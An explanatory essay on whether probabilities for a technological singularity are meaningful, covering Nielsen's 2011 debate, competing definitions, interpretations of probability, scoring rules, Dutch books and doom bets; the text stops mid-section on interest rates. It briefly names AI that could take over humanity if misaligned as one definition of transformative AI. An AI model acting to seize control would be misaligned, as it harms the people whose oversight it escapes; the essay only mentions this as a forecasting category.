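# Are long-range forecasts of a technological singularity premature, and what does a probability for one mean?

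## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machines exceed human intelligence and change the world drastically. Definitions vary, and "singularity-type event" covers anything that satisfies one of them. Most arguments about such an event concern whether and when it will happen. People also disagree about whether anyone yet knows enough to attach a probability to something so distant and poorly understood, and about what someone commits to by giving an opinion on it.

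A short exchange from January 2011 shows both sides of the argument about forecasts. In a blog post titled *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen multiplied ranges of probability for three successive steps and concluded that a reasonable person could put the probability of a singularity within a hundred years anywhere from 0.2 percent to just over 70 percent. One commenter replied that putting any kind of probability on a singularity is "extremely premature", though without denying that one would happen. The commenter objected that Nielsen had left out extinction-level events, solar flares and setbacks that nobody has the experience to imagine. The commenter added that experts in one test had done barely better than chance at predicting the world ten years ahead, and that science moves unevenly, with roadblocks in some places and sudden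 openings in others.

Nielsen replied that he had written the post to assess what other people say. Skeptics and enthusiasts both give opinions about whether the singularity will happen, and he argued that any such opinion implies something about its probability. Someone who says "It's all nonsense" is implicitly assigning it a very low probability. He added that such skeptics are doing this whether or not it is premature, and that he did not think anyone could justify their position.

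The commenter makes the prematurity claim, that present knowledge does not yet support any meaningful probability for the singularity. Nielsen makes the implied-probability claim, that anyone who gives an opinion on whether the singularity will happen also asserts something about its probability. For example, someone who calls the singularity nonsense implies an upper limit on its probability without naming a figure.

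The two claims can both be true. The prematurity claim is about what the evidence supports, while the implied-probability claim is about what speakers commit themselves to, and people often commit themselves to things without evidence. If both claims are true, everyone who says that the singularity is coming, or that it is not, has asserted something that present knowledge does not support. Only people who offer no opinion avoid this, and the commenter may have been one of them. If so, Nielsen's reply does not apply to the commenter, and the commenter's objection does not refute Nielsen, who expressly left open whether asserting probabilities is premature.

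Nielsen and his critic do disagree about how ignorance should affect a forecast. Nielsen argued in the post that giving a very high or very low probability amounts to claiming to understand why the event will or will not happen, and that even the leading experts do not understand brains or artificial intelligence well enough for that. He therefore treats ignorance as a reason to avoid extreme probabilities, while his critic treats it as a reason to avoid numbers altogether. Another reader of the post concluded that the less one knows, the wider the range of probabilities must be, and offered a range from one in a billion to 999,999,999 in a billion.

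### Where the idea comes from

According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would probably soon surpass human powers. The British statistician I. J. Good (1966) explained how this could happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) popularized the name "technological singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He used it to mean the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether through computers, networks, links between people and machines, or biology, and he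 thought that existing models of the world would no longer hold once it happened. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Good and Nielsen, to comment on the idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

Good and Vinge already expressed their forecasts in terms of probability. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." This is also a statement about probability, since people are surprised by what they thought unlikely. Turing described what would follow if machines began to think, without saying how likely that was.

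### Three readings of "probability"

Whether a figure such as 20 percent can apply to a singularity depends on what "probability" means, and philosophers disagree about that. Alan Hájek's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), covers the main interpretations. The important ones for this dispute are frequency, physical chance and credence.

On the frequency reading, a probability is a proportion. The probability that a newborn is a boy is the share of boys among births. Births are the reference class here, meaning the set of past cases from which the frequency is taken. This reading has trouble with events that happen only once. If somebody tosses a coin once and then melts it down, it has landed heads in all of its tosses or in none, so its probability of heads is 1 or 0, however biased the coin was. Richard von Mises, who identified probabilities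 with the frequencies that infinite sequences approach, accepted this limitation and held that the "probability of death" of a single person has no meaning at all.

One way to give a single event a probability is to place it in a larger class and use the frequency in that class, but then one has to choose the class. Hájek asks for his own probability of living to 80. He is a male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor of a certain kind, and the share who reach 80 presumably differs among these groups. The problem is harder for a singularity, because none has ever happened. A forecaster has to use a frequency from something else, perhaps from technologies that people once predicted or from past economic upheavals, and has to justify that choice.

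Physical chance is a tendency in the world that exists whether or not anybody knows about it. The usual example is a radium atom, which has a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years. Karl Popper called such tendencies propensities, and developed his theory of them to make sense of probability statements about single atoms. Some versions of the theory tie propensities to repeatable conditions, which excludes a singularity. Others allow a propensity to produce a particular result on a single occasion. Under these versions, the world of 2011 may have had a definite tendency to produce a singularity by 2111, but nobody knows how to measure it. The philosopher Donald Gillies rejects single-case propensities because no one can test statements about them.

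A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Arbital's online explainer *Interpretations of "probability"* uses the example of a coin that someone has already flipped and slapped against a wrist. "50 percent heads" describes the ignorance of a person who cannot see the coin, and one way to interpret the figure is that this person would bet on heads at even odds. Credences can apply to a single unrepeated event, and Nielsen was talking about credences when he asked what probability a reasonable person might assign. An objection in the style of von Mises therefore does not apply to his argument unless the objector also denies that degrees of confidence are probabilities.

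The weakness of this reading is that it permits so much. Orthodox Bayesians, in the tradition of Bruno de Finetti, ask only that a person's credences obey the rules of probability and that the person revise them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Someone can meet both demands and still be 99.9 percent sure of something absurd, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Objective Bayesians add that a rational person's evidence largely determines the credence. So it is easy to give "my credence in a singularity is 0.2" a meaning, but much harder to show that the evidence favors 0.2 over 0.02.

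### Calibration and scoring

The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, so Good's forecast failed. Vinge's window has about four years left. Good's failure does not show that his credence was unreasonable, because "more probable than not" allows for the event not happening. A person who makes many sound forecasts at 60 percent should expect about four in ten to fail.

For this reason, we judge probabilities over many forecasts. Forecasts are well calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often such events happen, so that events called 20 percent likely happen 20 percent of the time. Nielsen mentions a 1960 spelling experiment in which people were badly calibrated and overconfident. When they said they were 100 percent certain of a word, they spelled it correctly only 80 percent of the time.

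Good calibration does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who announces "30 percent" every morning has perfect calibration and tells the town nothing about any particular day. The Brier score, which the American statistician and weather forecaster Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalizes this fault as well as poor calibration. In its common form, for events that either happen or do not, it is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*:

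(*p* − *o*)²

Here *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The overall score is the average over many forecasts.

If a forecaster's real credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7, her expected score for announcing any number is 0.7 times that number's score if it rains plus 0.3 times its score if it stays dry.

| Announced probability | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Score she expects |
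|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

She does best by announcing 0.7. Announcing 0.9 would worsen her expected score exactly as much as announcing 0.5. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting their real credence. A reader of Nielsen's post asked whether the overconfidence experiments had used such a rule, because without one the subjects could have had good reasons to misstate their beliefs. Nielsen remembered an experiment in which people gambled on their answers, but could not recall the reference.

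Scoring helps much less with a singularity, because one event yields only one score. If Good's phrase meant 0.6, he scored 0.36, and a skeptic who had said 0.05 would have scored 0.0025. The skeptic would have the better score even if the evidence of the 1960s had supported exactly 0.6. Scores also differ very little between small probabilities. If no singularity comes, a forecast of 1 in 100 scores 0.0001, and a forecast of 1 in 10,000 improves on that by less than 0.0001, though the two probabilities differ a hundredfold. One can still score the same people on other questions, and then ask whether their skill at those carries over.

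### Three charges in the word "premature"

People who call a probability premature may be claiming that the number has no meaning, that it has a meaning but no support, or that it has some support but nobody should use it.

Two readers of Nielsen's post objected that such a probability has no meaning. One called the exercise silly because nobody knows what intelligence is or how to measure it beyond the human range, and thought Nielsen could as well have estimated how many angels can dance on the head of a pin. The other said such equations illustrate probabilistic reasoning beautifully but are otherwise often meaningless. If they are right, "20 percent" doesn't estimate anything. The problem may be that the event is defined too vaguely for anyone to tell whether it has happened, which a sharper definition would fix. Or it may be that probability doesn't apply to single events at all, as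 von Mises thought. More knowledge would not answer his objection, because a first singularity will always be a single event, so "premature", which implies "not yet", is the wrong word for it.

The commenter who wrote "extremely premature" was making the no-support charge. On this view, "the probability is 20 percent" is an intelligible statement, but present knowledge gives no reason to prefer 20 percent to 2 percent or 80. Another reader, who worked on artificial general intelligence, made the same charge. This reader thought that if Nielsen had carried the uncertainty in his inputs through the calculation, the range might have run from 0.0001 percent to 99 percent, which amounts to saying that maybe it will happen and maybe it won't. The same reader then called the probability of its happening within twenty years "high", which illustrates Nielsen's point well.

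These charges need separate answers. Showing that credences apply to single events does not answer a critic who asks what evidence supports the figure, and a good forecasting record on other questions does not answer one who thinks that "singularity" refers to nothing definite. The word "meaningful" in the prematurity claim stated above can be read as covering both charges.

Nielsen later made the no-use charge himself, about a related number. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he considered his own "probability of doom", the probability that artificial superintelligence ends in catastrophe for humanity, and called the concept "badly misleading". He argued that the outcome depends on choices people can still make, and he had grown frustrated at hearing people at AI companies use the term fatalistically, as if their own choices could not change the result.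 He thought its main use was as marketing. He objected in the same way to asking how long superintelligence will take to arrive, which he thought makes sense only given assumptions about what people do. But he did give an estimate of a few years to a few decades, assuming, among other things, no major wars and no especially restrictive policies, so he was not pleading ignorance. Part of his complaint is about meaning, since he thinks a forecast that leaves out human choices is incomplete, but most of it is about how people think and act once they have such a number. This is compatible with his 2011 reply, which used probabilities to test other people's confidence, because one can do that while thinking that the same kind of figure is a poor guide to action.

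## Whether the event is defined well enough to have a probability

Only a statement that is true or false can have a probability. "The singularity will happen" qualifies only when somebody specifies what would make it true. Several authors have done so, but they describe different events, and a reasonable person could give those events very different probabilities.

### Four definitions

Good's definition requires a machine far more intelligent than any human, while Vinge's covers greater-than-human intelligence produced by any technology. A drug that made some people more intelligent than anyone before them would therefore meet only Vinge's definition.

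The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) summarized the book's thesis that by about 2045, advances in AI, neuroscience, nanotechnology and other fields will let people leave biology behind, upload their brains to computers and live forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, commented below Aaronson's post that self-improving AI, in Kurzweil's account, only keeps technological progress on its present curve. Kurzweil's future therefore does not require an intelligence explosion, and an explosion would not bring about that future if the resulting machines did nothing about human death.

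In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defined three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. By "singularity" he meant Good's intelligence explosion continuing until AI++ exists. Good's machine could exist without leading to AI++ if each improvement were harder than the one before.

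Chalmers also described a looser and a stricter use of the word. In the loose sense, a singularity is ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite. The argument for that supposes that machines as capable as human engineers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The total time is

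2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and infinitely many doublings fit into it. Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics would stop this process before infinity. A strict singularity therefore deserves a probability close to zero, while the loose sense arguably fits the last two centuries. Someone who calls the singularity nonsense and someone who calls it certain may have no disagreement about the future at all.

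### The clarity test

Decision analysts, who help people choose under uncertainty, use the clarity test to check a definition. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but will not guess what the forecaster meant. The definition is clear enough if the clairvoyant could say whether the event will happen. "At least 20 millimeters of rain in this gauge on June 1, 2030" passes the test, unlike "bad weather in June."

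A definition has to work for every way the twentieth century could have gone, and Good's does not. If a machine of 1999 had been slightly better than people at everything, the clairvoyant could not have said whether it was "far" better. Good's forecast looks clear in hindsight because no machine of 2000 came anywhere near his definition.

Vinge's wording avoids "far" but leaves unclear what counts as an intelligence. He allowed for networks and for links between people and machines, so a company with good computers might already qualify, since it solves problems that no single person could. One commenter on Nielsen's post argued that everyone is already a cyborg in this sense. The commenter added that the singularity has already happened for his mother, who cannot use a computer.

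Kurzweil's definition is hard to apply partly for a philosophical reason. The clairvoyant could report that a computer will run an exact copy of a woman's brain and that the copy will claim to be her. But whether she has survived is a question about personal identity, which Chalmers treats as open, and more facts about the future might not settle it. "Living forever" is well defined enough for a clairvoyant who sees all of time to check, but nobody else could ever score the forecast.

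Chalmers stipulated that only behavior counts as intelligence, so nobody has to decide whether the machines are conscious. He acknowledged that his definitions assume that any two systems can be compared on a single scale of intelligence, and that critics may deny that such a scale exists. Without it, the clairvoyant cannot compare the distance from mouse to human with the distance from human to machine. Chalmers also predicted AI++ only "absent defeaters," such as disasters or a decision to prevent it. If a nuclear war ended the research, his prediction would no longer apply, but it would not have been false. A probability for his claim is therefore conditional on there being no defeaters, and it should be higher than the probability that AI++ will arrive.

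### Why the forecast needs a date

No observation could ever refute "there will be a singularity," because it might still come next year. Skeptics could never turn out to be right, and believers could never turn out to be wrong. The probability also depends heavily on the period. Suppose that a singularity has a 1 percent chance of happening in each year in which it has not happened yet. The probability that it happens within *n* years is then

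1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10 percent for ten years, 63 percent for a hundred and more than 99.99 percent for a thousand. Someone with this view could truthfully call a singularity unlikely, likely or practically certain. An undated forecast is therefore hardly a forecast.

Chalmers can sound like a skeptic or an enthusiast about human-level AI, depending on the deadline. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades, but also that his credence in it arriving before 2100 was somewhere over one half.

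### How Nielsen changed his definition

Nielsen set a limit of 100 years, but he had trouble with the rest of his definition. It consisted of three events:

- **A:** People build computers of at least human intelligence within the 100 years.
- **B:** Those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people.
- **C:** This transforms the world until it is "utterly unrecognizable."

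A commenter, Tim Tyler, objected that the continents would still be there, and gave a very low probability to anyone failing to recognize the planet. Nielsen agreed that the phrase was too vague and suggested using only Vinge's term, "the post-human era," but that is hardly clearer. Another commenter then said that a person from before the industrial revolution would already find today's world utterly unrecognizable. Tyler's strict reading made the event very unlikely, while the other commenter's looser reading meant it had already happened. Nielsen replied that he regretted the phrase, and that C was about humans no longer being the most intelligent race on Earth.

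This restatement affects Nielsen's result, though he left his figures unchanged. He had let a reasonable skeptic put the probability of C, given B, as low as 0.2, partly because some skeptics doubt that superintelligent machines would take any interest in people or affect them. That doubt is relevant to whether the world becomes unrecognizable, but hardly to whether humans remain the most intelligent race, because once B has happened they almost certainly do not. The probability of C given B should then be close to 1, and replacing 0.2 with 1 raises the bottom of his range from 0.2 percent to 1 percent.

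### Foreseeing the transition and foreseeing what follows

Vinge's claim that existing models of the world would fail after the transition is different from the claim that nobody can foresee the transition itself, though the two are easily confused. One of Nielsen's commenters dismissed both predictions about life after a singularity and predictions about when it would come, but the two dismissals need separate arguments. An amateur can be nearly sure of losing to a chess champion without foreseeing any of the champion's moves. Vinge himself gave dates for the transition, though he thought nobody could foresee its aftermath.

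Aaronson doubted that the aftermath of a singularity would be beyond human understanding. He pointed out that above a certain threshold every computer can simulate every other, though perhaps much more slowly. If minds are like computers in this respect, people could understand the history that superhuman machines made, but only by replaying it "in extreme slow motion." If a singularity is incomprehensible by definition and Aaronson is right, no singularity will ever happen, however capable machines become. A forecaster therefore has to say whether incomprehensibility is part of the definition or only a prediction about the event.

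### Can a vague event have a probability?

These difficulties support the objection that a probability for a singularity has no meaning. On this view, "There will be a singularity by 2100" has no probability because it would be neither true nor false in some possible futures. A commenter on Aaronson's post argued that people would also keep changing the standard. He wrote that teenagers with MP3 players complain only that the players are improving too slowly, and that people will say of a machine that learns as humans do, "That's not really intelligence."

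The objection is right that such a claim may have no exact probability, but vagueness usually affects only some of the possible futures. Suppose a forecaster gives 30 percent to futures that everyone would call a singularity, 50 percent to futures that nobody would, and 20 percent to futures about which informed people would disagree. Her probability for a singularity is then between 30 and 50 percent, depending on how she counts the disputed futures. That range is imprecise, but it is still inconsistent with an estimate of 1 percent.

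In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord made a more practical case for vague terms in *Broad Timelines*, an essay from the research group Forethought. He imagined hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds and talk about how wonderful it would be to stand inside or above a cloud. Hours into the climb, a faint haze appears, gradually thickens and later clears, and at no point can the hikers say that they have just entered or left the cloud. Yet they were certainly inside it at some time and above it later. The idea of the cloud was also useful to them, because they had brought ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view. Ord compares the cloud to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board, and being above it to superintelligence. He thinks that such concepts are useful at a distance and much less useful close up.

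Ord says the haze has already begun. He cites a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued existing AI should count as AGI. He would set the bar a little higher, but he accepts that the matter is debatable.

Disagreement over what counts as AGI damages short-range forecasts more than long-range ones. Suppose ten years pass between the first system that some people call AGI and the first that nobody can deny is AGI. That gap makes little difference to a 2011 forecast about the next hundred years, but it could cover the whole span of a 2026 forecast about the next five. Ord's defense therefore works better for Nielsen's original question than for the current question of whether AGI will arrive by 2030.

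### Three definitions and one number

Ord's own forecasts are for "transformative AI." His three examples of what might qualify are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (had the wrong goals), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A forecaster could treat these as separate definitions with the same deadline. The probabilities below are invented.

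| By the end of 2045 | Probability | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI has doubled the rate of technological progress | 0.50 | How to measure progress |
| AI could take over if it were misaligned | 0.30 | What would happen in a case that may never arise |
| AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable | 0.15 | Whether to count children and the retired |

If someone asks her for the probability of "a singularity," she could give several answers. The probability that at least one of these things happens is between 0.50 and 0.95. It is 0.50 if the other two happen only when progress doubles, and 0.95 if no two of them happen together. The probability that all three happen is at most 0.15. She could also average the three figures to get 0.32, but that is the probability that a definition picked at random from the table comes true, which few people want to know. Her answer has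 a definite meaning only if she says how she combined the definitions. Otherwise, two people who agree on every row of the table could report 50 percent and 15 percent and think they disagree.

Published forecasts mix definitions in the same way. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ord contrasts this with the forecast of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. The two men do disagree, but part of the gap of almost two decades may arise because Amodei is forecasting when AI will be able to do the work, while Erdil is forecasting when the economy will have handed the work over to it. Survey answers also change with the wording of the question.

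### Resolution criteria and the Riemann hypothesis

Forecasting sites deal with vagueness by publishing resolution criteria, the conditions under which a forecast counts as true or false. Metaculus, one such site, opened a question in 2020 about the date of the first general AI system. To count, a single system has to hold a two-hour conversation while judges try to expose it as a machine, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. It also has to average 90 percent on a large set of exam questions and solve 90 percent of a set of programming problems on the first attempt.

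These criteria are much clearer than "AGI," but they describe a different event. They would exclude a system that could design its own successors but failed at the model car, and include one that passed every test even if it left the world much as it was. The result also depends on whether anyone runs the tests.

Aaronson suggested a simpler marker in 2008. He agreed that "singularity" was a moving target and that people might be unable to define greater-than-human intelligence, but he thought they could recognize clear signs of it. His example was a machine that could take a second or less to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. Another commenter, William Newman, thought this standard was much too high and that machines ten or a hundred times better than people at designing AI might already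 justify the word "singularity."

Whether someone has proved the Riemann hypothesis is a clear-cut question. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote in a letter, quoted in the newsletter post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's existing statement.

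The question was clear, but people were not good at answering it. According to the newsletter post, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035 a week earlier.

Aaronson's marker is harder to judge. Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks (roughly 3.6 million seconds) for the proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and Alpöge directed the search. Taken literally, the marker is still far off. But Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis the one mathematical result "named, in advance" as a warning of dangerously advanced AI, mentioned no time limit, and by his standard the warning has come. It is also unclear what the proof indicates, so people can still disagree about the event even after a clear marker for it has been met. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that superintelligence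 may be very close, but also that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and coding.

Even a forecast about the Riemann hypothesis can become vague with a small change of wording. "Someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2030" has come true, but whether "Someone will win the prize for it by 2030" comes true depends on how the Clay Mathematics Institute interprets its own rules. Before it awards the million-dollar prize, the institute requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era," and the institute has not decided whether Alpöge should get the prize.

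Two months before the proof, Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complained about people who deny that AI will ever do something and then, once it does, insist that nobody denied it. To keep the standard from moving, he imagined sending the news of recent weeks back twenty years and asked whether he would have agreed then that it looked like the beginning of an AI singularity. His answer was "yes, absolutely" (quoted in Tabarrok, 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*), and he concluded that the singularity had already started.

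This test holds people to their earlier standards, but a clairvoyant could not settle whether something "looked like the beginning." Aaronson's own standard in 2008 was also different. He explained then that he meant overcoming death and misery, for example by uploading brains to computers, which nobody has done. If someone in 2008 gave a 20 percent probability to a singularity starting by 2026, it would count as having started by the standard in Aaronson's later post but not by the one in his 2008 post.

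## What a person commits to by stating a probability

Suppose two people agree on a definition of a singularity and a deadline, and one of them says that its probability is 20 percent. If the figure is her credence, it should affect what she does and limit what else she can consistently believe. According to one view, about a century old, she has named the price at which she would bet.

### Credences as betting prices

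In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926 and published after his death, the philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931) treated a degree of belief as a disposition to act, which one can measure by the wagers a person will accept. For example, someone who assigns a probability of 0.2 to a singularity by 2100 should consider 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens and nothing if it does not. She should be glad to buy the ticket for less or sell it for more.

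Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who published his own version in 1937, saw that some combinations of prices guarantee a loss. Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if there is a singularity by 2100 for 40 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if there isn't for 70 cents. A bookmaker can sell her both for $1.10. Exactly one will pay $1, so she loses 10 cents. If her prices were 10 and 70 cents, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and she would later owe him $1, a loss of 20 cents. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and Hájek calls credences incoherent if they expose a person to one.

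A bookmaker can exploit less obvious mistakes too. Take Nielsen's first two steps, human-level computers (A) and their self-improvement far beyond people (B). Suppose someone gives A a probability of 0.5, and B a probability of 0.5 if A happens. She should then give 0.25 to both happening, but she finds the whole story plausible and says 0.4. De Finetti treated "B if A happens" as a bet that is called off, with all money returned, if A does not happen. The bookmaker can offer her three bets at prices set by her probabilities. The table shows her gains and losses in dollars.

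| Her bet | A and B | A without B | No A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a $1 ticket on A and B for $0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Sells a $1 ticket on B for $0.50, off if A fails | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Sells a $0.50 ticket on A for $0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Total | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

She loses 15 cents in every case, the difference between 0.40 and 0.25. So someone who accepts a probability for each of Nielsen's steps, given the steps before it, cannot reject the product of those probabilities just because it looks too high or too low.

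Hardly anyone meets such a bookmaker, and anyone who did could refuse the bets. Defenders of the argument usually reply that the loss is only a symptom of the underlying fault, which is that she values the same thing differently depending on how it is described. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the possibility of a Dutch book only in passing, and philosophers have argued ever since about what he meant it to show and whether any version of the argument succeeds.

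Even if this argument succeeds completely, it shows only that a person's probabilities must be consistent with one another, as orthodox Bayesians demand. It gives no reason to prefer a skeptic's probability of 0.001 for a singularity to an enthusiast's 0.7. Ramsey distinguished this "lesser logic" of consistency from a larger logic concerned with whether beliefs are any good.

The argument also fails to show that everyone must assign a probability. The online essay *The Credence Assumption* quotes a writer who thinks that people have to assign probabilities even to claims about how many people will ever live, because a bookmaker could exploit anyone who didn't. The essay replies that the argument applies only to people who already attach a number to each of their beliefs, and that no law of nature forces anyone to do so. This seems right, because a bookmaker can't exploit someone who names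 no betting prices.

She can even name some prices without exposing herself to a guaranteed loss. For example, she could be willing to buy the ticket on a singularity for 5 cents or less, sell it for 60 cents or more, and decline to trade at any price in between. Hájek's simplest version of the argument excludes this case by assuming that people buy and sell at the same price, an assumption he later relaxes. The gap between 5 and 60 cents is one way to express ignorance with an interval. Theorems that derive credences from choices exclude such gaps by assuming that a person can rank any two options.

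### When winning makes the money worth less

Ramsey's method for measuring a person's beliefs relied on propositions he called "ethically neutral", meaning that the person does not care for its own sake whether they are true. The result of a coin toss is usually neutral, but a singularity is not. If one happens, a dollar may be worth very little to the person, either because machines have made nearly everything cheap or because the person has died.

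The effect on her betting price is easy to work out. Let *p* be her credence and *q* the price of a $1 ticket, and suppose that she settles up only once the outcome is known. If the event happens, she gains 1 − *q* dollars, each worth *u*_E to her. If it does not, she loses *q* dollars, each worth *u*_N. She breaks even when

*p*(1 − *q*)*u*_E = (1 − *p*)*q* *u*_N,

which rearranges to

*q*/(1 − *q*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*u*_E/*u*_N).

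The odds in her price are her real odds multiplied by the relative value of a dollar after a singularity. If she considers a singularity as likely as not (*p* = 0.5) and expects a dollar to be worth a tenth as much afterward, the odds in her price are 0.1, so *q* is about 0.09 and she will pay only about 9 cents. Someone who took this price for her credence would mistake her for a skeptic.

The distortion can also go the other way. A translator who expects machines to destroy her livelihood may value a dollar far more in that future than in one where she still has work. People with very different beliefs could therefore quote the same 9 cents.

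| Value of a dollar after a singularity, compared with no singularity | Credence behind a price of 9 cents |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 50 percent |
| The same | 9 percent |
| Ten times | 1 percent |

A Dutch book cannot reveal this mismatch between prices and credences. By the same calculation, the person with a credence of 0.5 who pays 9 cents for a ticket on a singularity would pay 91 cents for a ticket against it. These prices add up to $1, so they satisfy the rules of probability even though they differ from her credences.

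We could correct for this by asking her what a dollar would be worth to her after a singularity. But she probably knows as little about that as about whether a singularity will happen, so the bet would depend on two poorly known numbers instead of one. The method fails for human extinction, because a dollar would be worth nothing to her if she won. She should therefore pay nothing for the ticket, whether her credence is 1 percent or 99 percent.

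### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets on extinction cannot collect after winning. The economist Bryan Caplan, who considers worries about AI destroying the world fanciful, and Yudkowsky, who takes them seriously, solved this problem by having the optimist pay first. Caplan (2017) reported that he gave Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. The terms are unusually explicit. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth."

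This solves the problem of collecting, but it does not show what Yudkowsky's credence is. He receives $100 and can expect to repay $200 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is his credence in doom. If he cares equally about a dollar in 2017 and an inflation-adjusted dollar in 2030, the deal favors him only if *p* is above 50 percent. If he discounts later money by 2 percent a year, the threshold falls to about 35 percent. If a bank would lend him $100 at 2 percent above inflation, he would owe it only about $129 in 2030, and he would not have to repay that loan if the world ended either. The bank loan would then be better than the bet however certain he was of doom. The economist Scott Sumner made this point in the comments when he asked how the bet differed from any other loan.

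Caplan more or less agreed, describing it as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent after inflation, since at that rate he could double his $100 by 2030 without Yudkowsky's help. Other commenters pointed out that he was also betting on Yudkowsky's ability and willingness to pay. Yudkowsky's motives make it even harder to infer his credence from the bet. He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to help the world survive. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view.

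In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that Greg Colburn accepted the same terms and deadline, taking $250 and agreeing to repay $500. With less than four years left, Colburn was borrowing at a rate of at least about 19 percent a year above inflation. Few people would do that if they could get a cheaper loan and had no interest in making a point, so his bet is better evidence of alarm than Yudkowsky's was. Caplan added that he had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, as he thought they would if they believed what they said. One reply, based on the formula, is that the debt comes due only if the world survives, and someone who fears for the world may value money most in that case, because she will still have a life to pay for.

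Caplan has also bet with Holden Karnofsky, whose definition of "transformative AI" many later forecasters adopted. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* explains that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. He wins $5,000 if either happens by the end of 2044, so he doesn't have to say which he expects. But the $5,000 may be worth much less to him if the change is good than if it is bad. Even a carefully negotiated price for this bet would therefore reflect both his credences in the two outcomes and how much he thinks money would be worth in each.

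### Reading a probability off interest rates

People who buy a thirty-year bond are also betting on the future, and with far larger sums. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using their behavior to forecast AI. People who expect to be much richer in thirty years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have even less. If many investors expected either, lenders would be scarce and real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise. In the simplest case,

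*r* = *ρ* + *σg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* the growth rate. *ρ* measures how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and *σ* measures how much they want to even out their consumption over time. Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after the same Frank Ramsey. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *σ* at 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

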